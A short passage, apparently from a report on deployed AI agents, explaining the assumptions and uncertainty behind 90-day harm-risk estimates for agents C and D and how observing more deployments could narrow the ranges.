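The 90-day figures assume that after day 30 each agent's hazards stay at their average for days 15 to 30. The ranges beside them show the risk if the hazard of harm halved or doubled after day 30, and they don't include sampling error. Without any assumption about later hazards, the estimates show only that the 90-day risk is between 13% and 59% for C and between 7% and 55% for D, because nearly half of deployments would still be running on day 30. The developer could narrow these ranges by leaving some of those deployments running under observation.
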